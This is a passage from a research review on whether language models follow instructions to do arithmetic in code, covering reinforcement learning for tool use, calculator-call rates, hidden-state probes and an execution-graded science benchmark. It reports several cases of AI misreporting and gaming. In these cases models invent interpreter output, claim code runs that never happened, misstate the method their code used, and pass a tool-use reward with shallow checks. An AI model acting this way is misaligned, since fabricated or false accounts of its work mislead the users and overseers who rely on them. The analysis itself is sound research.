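1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, known as rollouts.
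2. The software runs each code block as the model finishes it and inserts the output, or the last line of the error message if the code fails.
3. A script scores the final answer, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
4. Training makes the tokens in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse rollouts less likely.

The size of the push in the last step depends on how a rollout's reward *r* compares with the others for the same problem:

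A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose eight of the 16 rollouts use code and six of those are correct, compared with two of the eight without code. The mean reward is then 0 and the standard deviation 1, so every correct rollout gets A = 1 and every wrong one A = −1. These values sum to +4 for the rollouts with code and −4 for those without. Training therefore makes code more likely on such problems, even though the reward does not depend on code use. If both groups had been equally accurate, training would not have favored either, which is one reason why rewarding correct answers may not teach a model to obey instructions to use code.

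A rollout also contains the output of the code, which the model did not write. When `print(4817 * 396)` returns 1907532, the model reads the number, but ToRL leaves it out of the loss, so training does not make the model more likely to write it. Li, Zou and Liu did this to keep the model from memorising outputs. Including them would also train the model to predict what a program returns, the skill it would need to make up a result.

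An average training step took 118 seconds without the interpreter, 237 with one code run per rollout and 288 with two. Li, Zou and Liu therefore allowed only one run by default, although a second raised average accuracy by about two points. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run. Unlike CoRT's smaller penalty, this did not help, and they suspect it encouraged overly simple code.

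In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They replaced hand calculations in long prose solutions with code and its output, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result. The reinforcement learning used the same rewards as ToRL and also left the interpreter's output out of the loss. The final model solved 67.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 40.9% after fine-tuning alone and 40.0% for a version trained by reinforcement learning in text only.

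### More code, under an unchanged prompt

In a third study, *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a prompt that made code optional ("if needed, you can choose to write python code"). In all three studies, the share of responses containing code ended up high.

| Study | Prompt | Code early in training (%) | Code later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
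| Li, Zou and Liu | Asks for programs | 40 | 80, after 100 steps |
| Feng and colleagues | Permits code | – | Almost 98 |
| Bai and colleagues | Permits code | Over 85 | Nearly 100 |

Code use does not always rise steadily during training. In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), the share of responses containing code dipped at first and then rose significantly, but the models mostly settled on solutions that ran code only a few times.

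These shares measure only how often the models wrote code, but there is also some evidence that code took over more of the calculation. Li, Zou and Liu found that the share of code written before the final answer, rather than afterward to check it, rose during training. During ReTool's training, code began earlier in the response, and the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Feng and colleagues attribute the shorter responses partly to code replacing long calculations.

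Feng and colleagues give the example of finding the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through the remainders in prose and reached a wrong answer. Afterwards, it used Python even for easy calculations such as `1000 % 7` and `100 % 7`, then used a program to search for the number. A developer who bans in-text arithmetic would want this sort of behaviour. But verification was still one of the two main purposes of ReTool's code, along with calculation, and the paper shows the purposes only as word clouds, so the balance between them is unclear.

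In an example from Bai and colleagues, the model delegated only part of the arithmetic to code. The problem was to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. The model reduced the real part in prose to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, doing several multiplications and additions itself. It then used Python to compute the final answer, √(324² + 432²) = 540.

Reinforcement learning does not lead every model to use more code. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) applied it directly to the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model drifted towards minimal tool use. They then gave the reward only if the answer was correct and the model had used the tool. Tool use rose at first, but the model often fell back on shallow checks of work it had already done in text, which could still earn the reward.

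Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning worked when each of the 4,000 solutions it was trained on had at least nine tool calls. Of the four sets of solutions compared, the one with at most one call per solution led to the lowest accuracy after reinforcement learning. The solutions with many calls also kept the model trying a wider range of approaches.

### Taking the interpreter away

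Bai and colleagues also tested their trained model without code execution on four sets of competition problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct. They report that the model did significantly worse than it did with the interpreter. Their explanation is that writing and running code had become a basic part of how the model worked, so it struggled to adapt without execution.

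Even a perfectly flexible model would be expected to do somewhat worse without the interpreter, because the interpreter helps with these problems. The original model also did better with code than without. Showing that training had made the model dependent on code would require comparing the trained model's text-only results with the original model's, and Bai and colleagues do not discuss that comparison.

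In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking only on solutions that used Python. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the model's accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. After training, 44% of its responses hit the length limit, compared with none before.

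In one of these responses, the model wrote a Python program, made up its output and reasoned from it. In the invented output, 31 could not be written as a sum or difference of exactly four powers of two. But 32 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 31, so running the program would have given the opposite result. The model repeated this cycle with other numbers, then got stuck writing almost the same line more than 1,500 times, until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

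This looks much more like a new habit than obedience. A model that wrote code because the prompt called for it should go back to prose when no interpreter is available. The reinforcement learning results also suggest a habit, since code use rose while the prompt stayed the same, and in two of the three studies the prompt permitted code but didn't require it. None of these studies tested this directly by leaving the interpreter connected and telling the trained model not to use it, or to use it only for checking.

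Cheng and colleagues found that the habit could be made to depend on the situation. When they mixed text-only solutions into the fine-tuning, accuracy without tools recovered to 49.0%. They then used reinforcement learning on 4,325 difficult problems, each presented both with and without tools. The final model scored 58.5% without tools, above the original, and 71.3% with them. The mixture and the reinforcement learning both contributed to this, and Cheng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on the tool version alone. The model also learned to respond to whether a tool was available, which is a simpler signal than an instruction about who should do the arithmetic.

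### Correct outputs that the model ignores

Even a model that runs code on every problem may not use the result. Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 responses from models trained for tool-integrated reasoning. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the audited model's reasoning contradicted the interpreter's output. In over half of these conflicts, the model followed its reasoning.

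Sometimes the code returned the right result and the model still gave a different answer. Xu and colleagues call this error "Tool Ignored", and it made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems. In their example, the model has to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The squared distance is y² + 2y + 18, or (y + 1)² + 17, so its minimum is 17. The code returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in prose and gave that as its answer.

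The audit covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Its headline figures also come only from wrong answers, where one would expect to find models wrongly overruling their code. Overruling faulty code may have produced correct answers, which these figures exclude. For a model that gets 55% of problems right, 15% of the errors is about 7% of all responses. That is still a lot for a developer who needs to know where each number came from.

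Using a model as judge adds further uncertainty. To detect ignored results, Xu and colleagues prompted the judge to check whether the code had returned a correct result, "including correct answer and correct thinking", but not whether the model had seen the result and rejected it. If a program correctly solved one step and the model then made a mistake in the next, the judge could have counted that as an ignored result. Xu and colleagues do not report checking the judge's labels against human ones.

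Overruling the code did not necessarily break an instruction, either. None of the prompts that Xu and colleagues print for the models in their experiments requires the model to adopt the code's output. SimpleTIR's prompt says that the result is only an aid and that "you can choose to believe or not believe it". The audit therefore measures how much these models rely on code's output, not how well they obey. Still, a model with the same tendency to overrule code would fail to comply in substance with an order to take its figures from code.

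### When to trust the code

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose needs no further training. It rests on the idea that a model writes code with more certainty when the reasoning before it is sound. Software measures this certainty by taking the probability of the model's likeliest token at each position in the code block and computing the geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The geometric mean is sensitive to a single doubtful token. If a block has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.50, the geometric mean C is about 0.957, while the ordinary average is about 0.966. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.96, so this block would narrowly fail under their formula but pass under the ordinary average.

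If C reaches the threshold, the software adds a sentence ending "i should believe the code execution result" to the model's reasoning. If not, it adds one about improving the code or reconsidering the approach. These sentences are phrased as the model's own thoughts, like the hint in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*.

The average gains of 4.1 to 7.5 points come from tests of eight models on five problem sets. ToRL's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.8% to 60.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter ReTool from 61.7% to 69.2%. The gains were uneven, with about two thirds of the smaller SimpleTIR's improvement coming from one set, Minerva, where its accuracy rose from 30.1% to 46.7%. The team also compared thresholds on the same five sets, which could slightly inflate the results. But the results changed little for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98, and three models also gained 4.4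 to 6.7 points on the 2025 AIME, which was not among the five sets.

When the threshold was so low that the models trusted every output, accuracy fell significantly. A faulty program can still run. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, all the code ran without error in 36.0% of the wrong responses. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues likewise found that using tools shifted errors away from arithmetic and towards faulty logic and assumptions.

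In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and secretly altered the numbers the code returned, scaling them to as much as double or as little as half and sometimes reversing the sign. The models adopted the false result 35.5% of the time. On problems they could solve without a tool, the rate was still 33.5% overall, ranging from 49% to 60% for four OpenAI models, compared with 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

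These models seem too trusting of code output, while those in the audit by Xu and colleagues seem too sceptical of it. The two groups of models differ, but the tasks may also explain much of the contrast. In a long competition problem, a model has often reached an answer in prose before the code runs, and the output can conflict with that answer. When a model sends a single calculation straight to Python, it may have no earlier answer for the output to contradict.

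If so, resisting a false output is partly a sign that the model has done arithmetic in its text. A model that had done no arithmetic of its own could notice a reversed sign or an implausible size, but it could hardly tell that a product was 3% too large. Forbidding in-text arithmetic therefore removes some protection against false outputs. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false results less often when told to verify them, but unless a model verifies with another tool, it has to do the arithmetic that the developer wanted to avoid.

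### Choosing the examples to start from

Because reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does, later teams put more effort into the examples they started from. Teams can generate these examples by prompting the model itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes the system prompt that DeepSeek used for this, which resembles an instruction a developer might write. It allows up to 20 code runs within the reasoning and includes the line "Call the Python tool early in your reasoning". Under this prompt, the model should prefer code to reasoning in language whenever possible and "let the code do the heavy lifting".

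DeepSeek's team assumed the model could follow explicit instructions accurately, but the prompt worked only occasionally. The reinforcement learning that built on those successes included 5,908 tasks with a code interpreter. DeepSeek illustrates its starting data with one programming problem under three system prompts, which call for reasoning without tools, tools without reasoning, and both. Training on such contrasting examples could teach a model to choose its method based on the prompt. DeepSeek's report on the model gives no figures for how often the finished version writes code under each prompt.

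Cheng and colleagues took their examples from a stronger model instead. They had first simply offered Python to two Qwen3 thinking models. The models made almost no calls, and their accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller one and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger. In one case, the larger model was counting arrangements and reached 75.625 in prose, which is impossible for a count. It then wrote a program that made the same faulty assumptions and rounded the result down, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

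They considered two teachers with nearly equal accuracy but very different habits.

| | gpt-oss-120b | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (%) | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (%) | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Problems with at least one tool call (%) | 99.7 | 66.4 |
| Average length of a code block (tokens) | 137 | 325 |
| Tool calls per response by a model trained on its solutions | 29.3 | 1.2 |

The last row comes from training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 16,000 solutions from each teacher. The version taught by gpt-oss-120b was more accurate, and its responses were about half as long. Cheng and colleagues think that short blocks of code are easier for a small model to write correctly and to build on. The gap would not have been predictable from the teachers' scores, so a developer training a model to delegate has to look at how a teacher reaches its answers as well as how many it gets right.

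They also kept only the problems on which the teacher did substantially better with Python than without. Training on these problems gave the model 75.0% accuracy on HMMT, compared with 69.6% for training on a random selection. But like Toolformer's filter, this selection leaves out most of the easy sums.

During fine-tuning, the larger model went through stages that Cheng and colleagues call form, substance and noise. At first it called the tool much more often, but its accuracy fell because many of the calls were repeated checks or did not help solve the problem. Later the number of calls levelled off, and accuracy rose as the calls became more useful. With more training, the model began to copy incidental features of the teacher's solutions, such as their length. Reinforcement learning succeeded only when it started from the middle stage. It collapsed when it started from the first stage,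 where the model called the tool often but had not learned to use it well.

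## Models of 2025 and 2026: a calculator offered, and code required

Researchers trained most of the models in the previous section specifically to use Python. Developers more often use a model as released and control only the prompt and the tools. They can make a calculator available without requiring the model to use it, or they can accept only code.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 called an optional calculator on 29% of word problems with large numbers. When researchers required it to write a Python function, its first attempt ran 99.8% of the time. The problems and tools also differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of requiring code.

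### A calculator the model may use

Wu and colleagues, whose tests of products and squares came up earlier, gave seven models the same problems under three conditions. In the first, the model had no calculator. In the second, the software forced a calculator call, and the model wrote the expression. In the third, the model read a description of the calculator and decided whether to use it. Only the third condition shows what models do when they are permitted to use a calculator. The second does not measure obedience, because the model did not decide whether to make the call.

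The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved without the calculator, and the percentage on which it chose to call it.

| Model | GSM-Hard, solved alone | GSM-Hard, called | Products, solved alone | Products, called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 29 | 99 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66 | 31 | 90 | 61 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62 | 63 | 42 | 97 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60 | 56 | 78 | 100 |
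| Gemma 3 27B | 59 | 94 | 42 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 52 | 5 | 31 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18 | 97 | 17 | 100 |

Ability explains only some of these differences. Mistral's model got fewer than a third of the products right without the calculator, yet called it for only 11% of them. GPT-5.5 hardly needed the calculator but called it for 66%. For squares of numbers with up to 40 digits, five of the seven models called it every time, gpt-oss-120b 97% of the time, and Mistral's model 56% of the time. GPT-5.5 got nearly all the products and squares right, avoiding the errors GPT-4o made on mid-sized numbers.

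Offering a calculator still doesn't ensure that every figure comes from a tool. When the calculator was optional, GPT-5.5 answered 71% of the word problems and 34% of the multiplication problems without it. On a word problem with several steps, the model may call the calculator and still do some of the arithmetic in its text.

### Need, benefit and the model's own view

Wu and colleagues say that a model needs the calculator for a problem if it gets the answer wrong without it, and benefits from the calculator if it also gets the answer right with it. By the first definition, GPT-5.5 needed the calculator for about 1% of the products.

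On GSM-Hard, the calculator could have corrected only 1% to 8% of the answers, depending on the model, and 4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score rose from 72% to 73% when calls were optional and to 75% when the software forced a call, so it made many calls that changed nothing and missed several that would have helped. Most of its remaining errors were evidently not arithmetic errors, and some may come from GSM-Hard's imperfect answer key.

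Forcing the call lowered the score of every other model on GSM-Hard. Mistral's fell from 52% to 28% and Llama's from 18% to 2%. Llama gained 10 correct answers and lost 219. Wu and colleagues point out that solving a word problem requires finding the right steps as well as calculating. The scores probably fell because the models had to write the expression before they had worked through the problem.

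The same difficulty grows in longer tasks. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests web-browsing agents on chores such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts of a forum. An agent has to find and remember 40 numbers before a calculator can help. GPT-5 completed at most 48.3% of the chores. The human participants completed about half, and miscounting was among their mistakes.

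Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, in separate prompts that did not describe the calculator. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help on GSM-Hard. It sometimes called the calculator on GSM-Hard problems for which it had reported no need, and it often did so on the products. These results are not necessarily inconsistent, since a model can predict that it will get a sum right and still have been trained to use a tool for it. The self-reports are also weak evidence, because in the web-search part of the study they changed noticeably when the researchers reworded the question.

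For a developer who wants a record of every calculation, a call without need is no fault.

### Can a model's internal states show when it needs a tool?

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a prompt's wording can influence such decisions. Their main test has 2,250 tasks of 15 kinds, including arithmetic, factual questions and predicting what a program prints. A third of the tasks are easy enough for most models to do alone, and another third are almost impossible without a tool. The six models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, ranged from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

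With no guidance on when to use tools, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. An instruction to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Wu and colleagues told Gemma to use tools only when it genuinely needed them, but it called the calculator for every product, including the 42% it could have done alone.

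A stronger prompt, which described tools as expensive and told the model to use them sparingly, reduced calls, but on hard tasks too. Sun and colleagues divided the accuracy a model lost by the drop in its average number of calls per task. By this measure, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 percentage points per call removed on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, making fewer calls at all three levels of difficulty but becoming slightly more accurate on easy and medium tasks and losing almost no accuracy on hard ones.

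Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting helped some and badly hurt others. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. A developer who read only the first sentence of such a response would think the model had obeyed.

Sun and colleagues then looked for the need in the model's hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads. They trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, in three steps:

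1. The model attempts every task without tools. The label *y* is 1 if it fails, which means that it needs a tool, and 0 if it succeeds.
2. The model reads each task again, and the software records the hidden states of all layers at the last token of the input, before the model writes anything.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from these numbers.

The probe's estimate has the form

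P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where *h* is the list of recorded numbers and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers trained it on 900 tasks and tested it on the other 2,250.

The probes' score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96. On the medium tasks alone they still scored between 0.83 and 0.91, which suggests that they weren't merely telling easy tasks from hard ones.

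The paper's title claims more than the probe result supports. The probe shows that the hidden states contain information about whether the model will fail, but not that the model uses that information to decide what to write. The training and test tasks also came from the same 15 kinds, so the probe may partly have learned which kinds of task each model tends to fail.

Depending on the probe's estimate, the software began the model's response with either "I need to use a tool for this question" or a sentence saying that the model could solve the problem directly. Across the models, this removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The best prompt with similar accuracy removed 4.2% of calls. As with the hints in START and CoRT, the inserted sentence worked where an instruction in the prompt had little effect.

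Wu and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the final layer alone. On GSM-Hard, it raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 65% to 67% and reduced calculator calls from 31% of problems to 27%. The gain was bound to be small because the calculator could correct only 4% of that model's answers.

Both methods predict whether a model would make a mistake without help, so they don't help a developer who wants every sum delegated. With an open model, it would be simpler to always insert the sentence about needing a tool, but neither study tested how well that works.

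### Code as the only accepted answer

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents AtmosCoder-Bench, a benchmark of 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and air pollution. The model must answer with a Python function called `solve()`. A script runs the function and accepts the result if it is within 5% of the reference value.

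One problem concerns sulphur dioxide over a city 13 km long, under a well-mixed layer of air 1.5 km deep. The wind blows along the city at 4 metres per second and brings in air with 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Every square metre of the city emits another 4.5 micrograms per second. A correct response could look like this:

```python
def solve(length_km=13, height_km=1.5, wind=4,
          background=10, emission=4.5):
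    added = emission * length_km / (wind * height_km)
    return {"1": {"value": background + added, "unit": "ug/m3"}}
```

The function returns 19.75. If a function fails to run, the script sends the error message back to the model, which tries again, up to five attempts in all. The model does not get another attempt if the function runs but returns a wrong number.

Ran and colleagues tested nine models in this way, seven of them with reasoning both on and off. The strong models easily followed the instruction in form. The paper reports how often the first function ran in four set-ups: 100% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 99.8% for GPT-5.5, 99.6% for DeepSeek-V4-flash and 93.1% for the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B.

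For three of the models, the researchers also collected answers in prose, with the final number in a box. The table compares the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Reasoning | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | On | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 90.8 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | On | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Off | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | On | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | Off | 79.4 | 80.3 |

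Requiring code changed accuracy by at most three points, and lowered it slightly in two of the six cases. Turning on reasoning made a larger difference for every model. Code had about as little effect here as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 on grade-school problems.

Over the whole benchmark, prose answers took about 1.5 times as many tokens as code. Even a problem with 11 parts took fewer than 40 lines of code. GPT-5.5 with reasoning reached the output limit before finishing seven of its 1,308 prose attempts, all on three very long problems. Those seven account for about half a point of its two-point deficit.

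Ran and colleagues argue that writing code makes a model carry out steps it would skip in prose. Their examples support this unevenly. In one problem, a particle's size depends on a correction factor that itself depends on the size, so solving it requires repeated approximation. Some prose responses stopped after one round, but 12 of 18 attempts in prose still succeeded, compared with 13 of 18 in code.

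A problem about water vapour near a cloud droplet shows a clearer gap. The answer should be negative, because the vapour flows towards lower concentrations. The models kept the minus sign in 14 of 18 programs but only 6 of 18 prose answers. In one of the failed programs, Qwen-3.6-27B wrote the correct law in a comment, added "so take the magnitude", and left the sign out of the next line, where a reader could see the error.

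### A stricter prompt, and another rule broken

The standard prompt in this benchmark lets the model reason in prose before it writes the function. Ran and colleagues compared it with a prompt that begins "You are a Python code generator" and allows only code, with no explanation.

| Model | Solved, reasoning allowed (%) | Solved, code only (%) | Problems with no working function, reasoning allowed | Problems with no working function, code only |
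|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 96.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8 | 88.9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.7 | 80.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 63.4 | 52.7 | 2 | 37 |

The stricter prompt hardly affected the three larger models, but Qwen-3.5-9B lost 10.7 points. The last two columns, which give averages per run after all five attempts, show 35 additional problems without a working function. These make up 8% of the benchmark, so they could explain up to eight of the lost points.

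In one of these problems, the model has to find how long it takes a slowly rotating column of air to spin up into a tornado. The answer is 5 × ln(100), or 23.03 minutes. Under the standard prompt, Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a function that returned this number. Under the code-only prompt, it used the same physics and formula, but defined the function as `def solve(zeta0, T_minutes, ...)` without default values for the inputs. The script calls `solve()` without arguments, so Python stopped with an error.

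Both prompts require every given value to be a parameter with a default. Qwen-3.5-9B followed the new restriction but broke this older rule. All 85 errors of this type in its code-only runs were the same mistake, and it failed the tornado problem in all three runs, even though it saw the error message after each attempt. It is unclear why the stricter prompt had this effect. Describing the model as a code generator may have led it to write functions in the usual way, in which inputs often have no defaults. Or the model may have needed the prose to keep track of the rules.

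Ran and colleagues describe the two prompts as identical apart from the model's role and the permission to reason, but the printed versions also differ in their instructions about arithmetic. The standard prompt requires that the function "must COMPUTE each answer from its parameters" and forbids a precomputed number. The other prompt, which is stricter about prose, contains neither instruction.

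The Qwen pair shows developers that each added instruction is something else for a small model to get wrong, and that testing only the new instruction would miss the damage. The tornado response would pass such a test because it contains only code.

### Claims of executions that never took place

In these experiments, the script runs the function only after the model has finished its response, so any statement in the response that the code has already run must be false. Ran and colleagues searched roughly 21,000 responses from eight set-ups, in code and prose, for wording typical of such statements. The search flagged 26, of which ten remained after two automated checks and a review by two experts.

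Eight of the ten came from the two ClimateGPT models, which specialise in climate questions and solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The other two came from Qwen-3.6-27B. The search found none from GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-flash, the only other models it covered. It did not cover the chain of thought and could miss unusual wording, so ten is a minimum.

In one case, ClimateGPT-70B wrote a correct function and then invented a session with a grading program, in which the answer appeared as 1,500,000. The function actually returns 0.000005. The real grading script ignored the invented session and marked the response correct.

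Qwen-3.6-27B's false report was much harder to spot. The model listed nine outputs and wrote, "The code produces these." When the researchers ran the code, the numbers matched for about six digits and then diverged, so the model had evidently predicted the results in text. Someone who read the answer without running the code would think the model had left all the arithmetic to the code.

A benchmark that checks only the final answer can reward this behaviour. Ran and colleagues re-examined published responses from AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier set of multiple-choice problems with one prompt that told models to run Python. One response gives an output of 3.87, although its code would have returned about 4.63. The benchmark counted the response as right because the invented figure matched the correct option.

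Stronger models made subtler false claims, misstating the method their code used. A problem on the spread of air pollution specified one published set of coefficients. GPT-5.5 with reasoning ran code that used a different set, but stated that it had used the one requested. Across all the models, only two of 48 attempts at this problem succeeded.

### What running the code can guarantee

As with PAL, a script takes the returned value as the answer, so the model cannot replace, miscopy or fabricate the result. A developer can do the same in a product by showing users the interpreter's number instead of the model's sentence about it.

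The set-up cannot guarantee that the function did the calculation. For the sulphur dioxide problem, a model could work out 19.75 in prose and return it directly:

```python
def solve(length_km=13, height_km=1.5, wind=4,
          background=10, emission=4.5):
    return {"1": {"value": 19.75, "unit": "ug/m3"}}
```

This response breaks the rule against precomputed numbers, but it would pass the script, because the grade depends only on the returned value. Ran and colleagues checked their reference solutions for the same fault in two ways. They searched each program for answers written in as constants, and they changed the inputs to see whether the output changed. If the wind doubles to 8 metres per second, the first function returns 14.875 and the second still returns 19.75. A developer could run the same checks on a model's code, but would have to change the inputs one at a time, because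 the output of a function that returned `background + 9.75` would change with the background level but not with the wind.

The benchmark includes 1,730 versions of its problems with new values. In 83,040 attempts at these, the models gave the answer to the original textbook problem 173 times (0.2%). This suggests that they rarely return memorised answers, but it would not reveal a model that worked out the new answer in its text and then wrote it into the function.

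Checking the function also misses everything the model wrote before it. The standard prompt allows a full solution in prose, so even a function that does the arithmetic may be only verification code for an answer the model has already worked out. Reasoning models have a lot of room to work out the answer first. DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote nearly four times as many tokens with reasoning on as with it off, for functions that had to do the same job. Outsiders cannot check whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the problem before writing the function, because their makers return only a summary of the reasoning.

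## Why a trained habit can outweigh the prompt

Some models that write good code still do arithmetic in prose when told to use code. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were hard to prompt into using code. The OpenMath-Nemotron models, which were trained with a different prompt for each mode, switched between prose and code. Several explanations are possible, and more than one can apply to the same model.

| Explanation | What the model should do | What should help |
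|---|---|---|
| Format habit | Respond in the form of its training examples, whatever the prompt | Training examples whose form changes with the prompt |
| Weak attention to the prompt | Miss facts in the prompt as well as orders | Repeating the order later in the text |
| Orders that don't reach the reasoning | Obey in the final answer but not in the chain of thought | Training on instructions about the reasoning |
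| Reward for correct answers alone | Use code only where it makes a correct answer more likely | A reward for obeying |
| Vague or negative wording | Obey some versions of an order and not others | A direct, positive order |

Tests of GPT-4o gave mixed support for overconfidence as an explanation. It is hard to distinguish from the effect of rewarding only answers, because under either explanation a model would do arithmetic in prose instead of code when it is confident of being right.

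### A habit learned in 300 steps

The clearest demonstration of a format habit involves no arithmetic. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, on a single task. The model read two sentences and had to answer "True" if one followed from the other and "False" if not. During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, each with a worked example. After 300 steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its translations from English into German were also "True" or "False".

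Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. To find out when it happens, they shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data, so the model could learn only that the answer is one of two words. They compared the gradients, the directions in which the real and shuffled data would change the model's parameters. At the start of training the two were almost identical (cosine similarity close to 1), so the model was mostly learning the format. By step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

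Their remedy uses this order of learning and has two stages:

1. They freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a short list of adjustable vectors placed before the input. Since the format is learned first, most of it should end up in these vectors.
2. They freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place and fine-tune the model, which now has less to learn about the format.

The soft prompt is removed for tasks with a different format. The resulting model scored 92.8% on the sentence task, slightly better than the 92.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 17.6% of the trivia questions correctly, the same as before training, while ordinary fine-tuning had reduced this to 0.15%. The model still lost about half of its already low score for German translation.

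In one variation of the experiment, the team included a worked example in ordinary language in every training input. Accuracy on the trivia questions still fell to 0.03%, so adding text to the prompt did not help when every response had the same form. In another variation, the team mixed the sentence task with translation from English into French. Trivia accuracy recovered to 15.8%, but the score for German translation stayed near zero, so a contrast between two formats protected some abilities and not others.

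By the same logic, a model fine-tuned only on prose should tend not to follow an instruction to write code. A model fine-tuned only on solutions with code should write code whatever the situation, as the small Qwen3 model did when it had no interpreter.

mT5 had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had little obedience to lose. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned the newer Llama 3 8B on single tasks and found that it did about as well with a plainly worded instruction as with the exact format used in training. They conclude that fine-tuning had not harmed its ability to follow instructions. But the instruction asked for the kind of task that the model had just practised, so the test doesn't show whether it would have obeyed an instruction to do something else.

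Their other results are closer to those for mT5. Models fine-tuned to choose between labels lost an average of 61.4% of their performance on tasks that involve writing text, while models fine-tuned to write text chose labels about as well as before. How much a model loses therefore depends on how narrow the trained format is.

### Less attention to the user's text

Some of the same researchers later studied how training changes the way a model reads its prompt. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), they hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and tested whether eight open models could retrieve it. Most models did worse after instruction tuning than before it. The tuned models improved when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's own, and some then did better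 than the original models. The tuned models could still find the sentence, but the markers triggered a learned bias that made them less likely to do so.

The bias showed up in the attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. With the markers in place, the models gave less weight to the user's text and more to their own. Wang and colleagues think this comes from training examples that a model can answer from what it already knows. Manually increasing attention to the user's text recovered only part of the loss. For Llama 2 13B, the share of keywords retrieved rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the markers.

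To remedy this, they added a special token to training requests whose responses drew heavily on the user's text. These made up about a tenth of the requests in one collection of conversations. Users can then add the token when they want the model to read closely. With Llama 2 7B trained on that collection, retrieval rose from 34% to 70%, but a judge model's rating of its general answers fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The token works much like a separate prompt for code, because training ties a behaviour to a signal the user controls.

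Retrieving a sentence differs from obeying an instruction. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also retrieved the sentence perfectly from texts of under 4,000 tokens, even though their attention had shifted in the same direction, so a shift in attention doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

An instruction may also lose influence as the text after it gets longer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the chain of thought, Qwen3-32B followed all of them in 59.3% of its responses, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Such a reminder would come too late for an instruction to leave arithmetic to code, because the model could already have done the arithmetic in its reasoning.

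### Instructions about the reasoning

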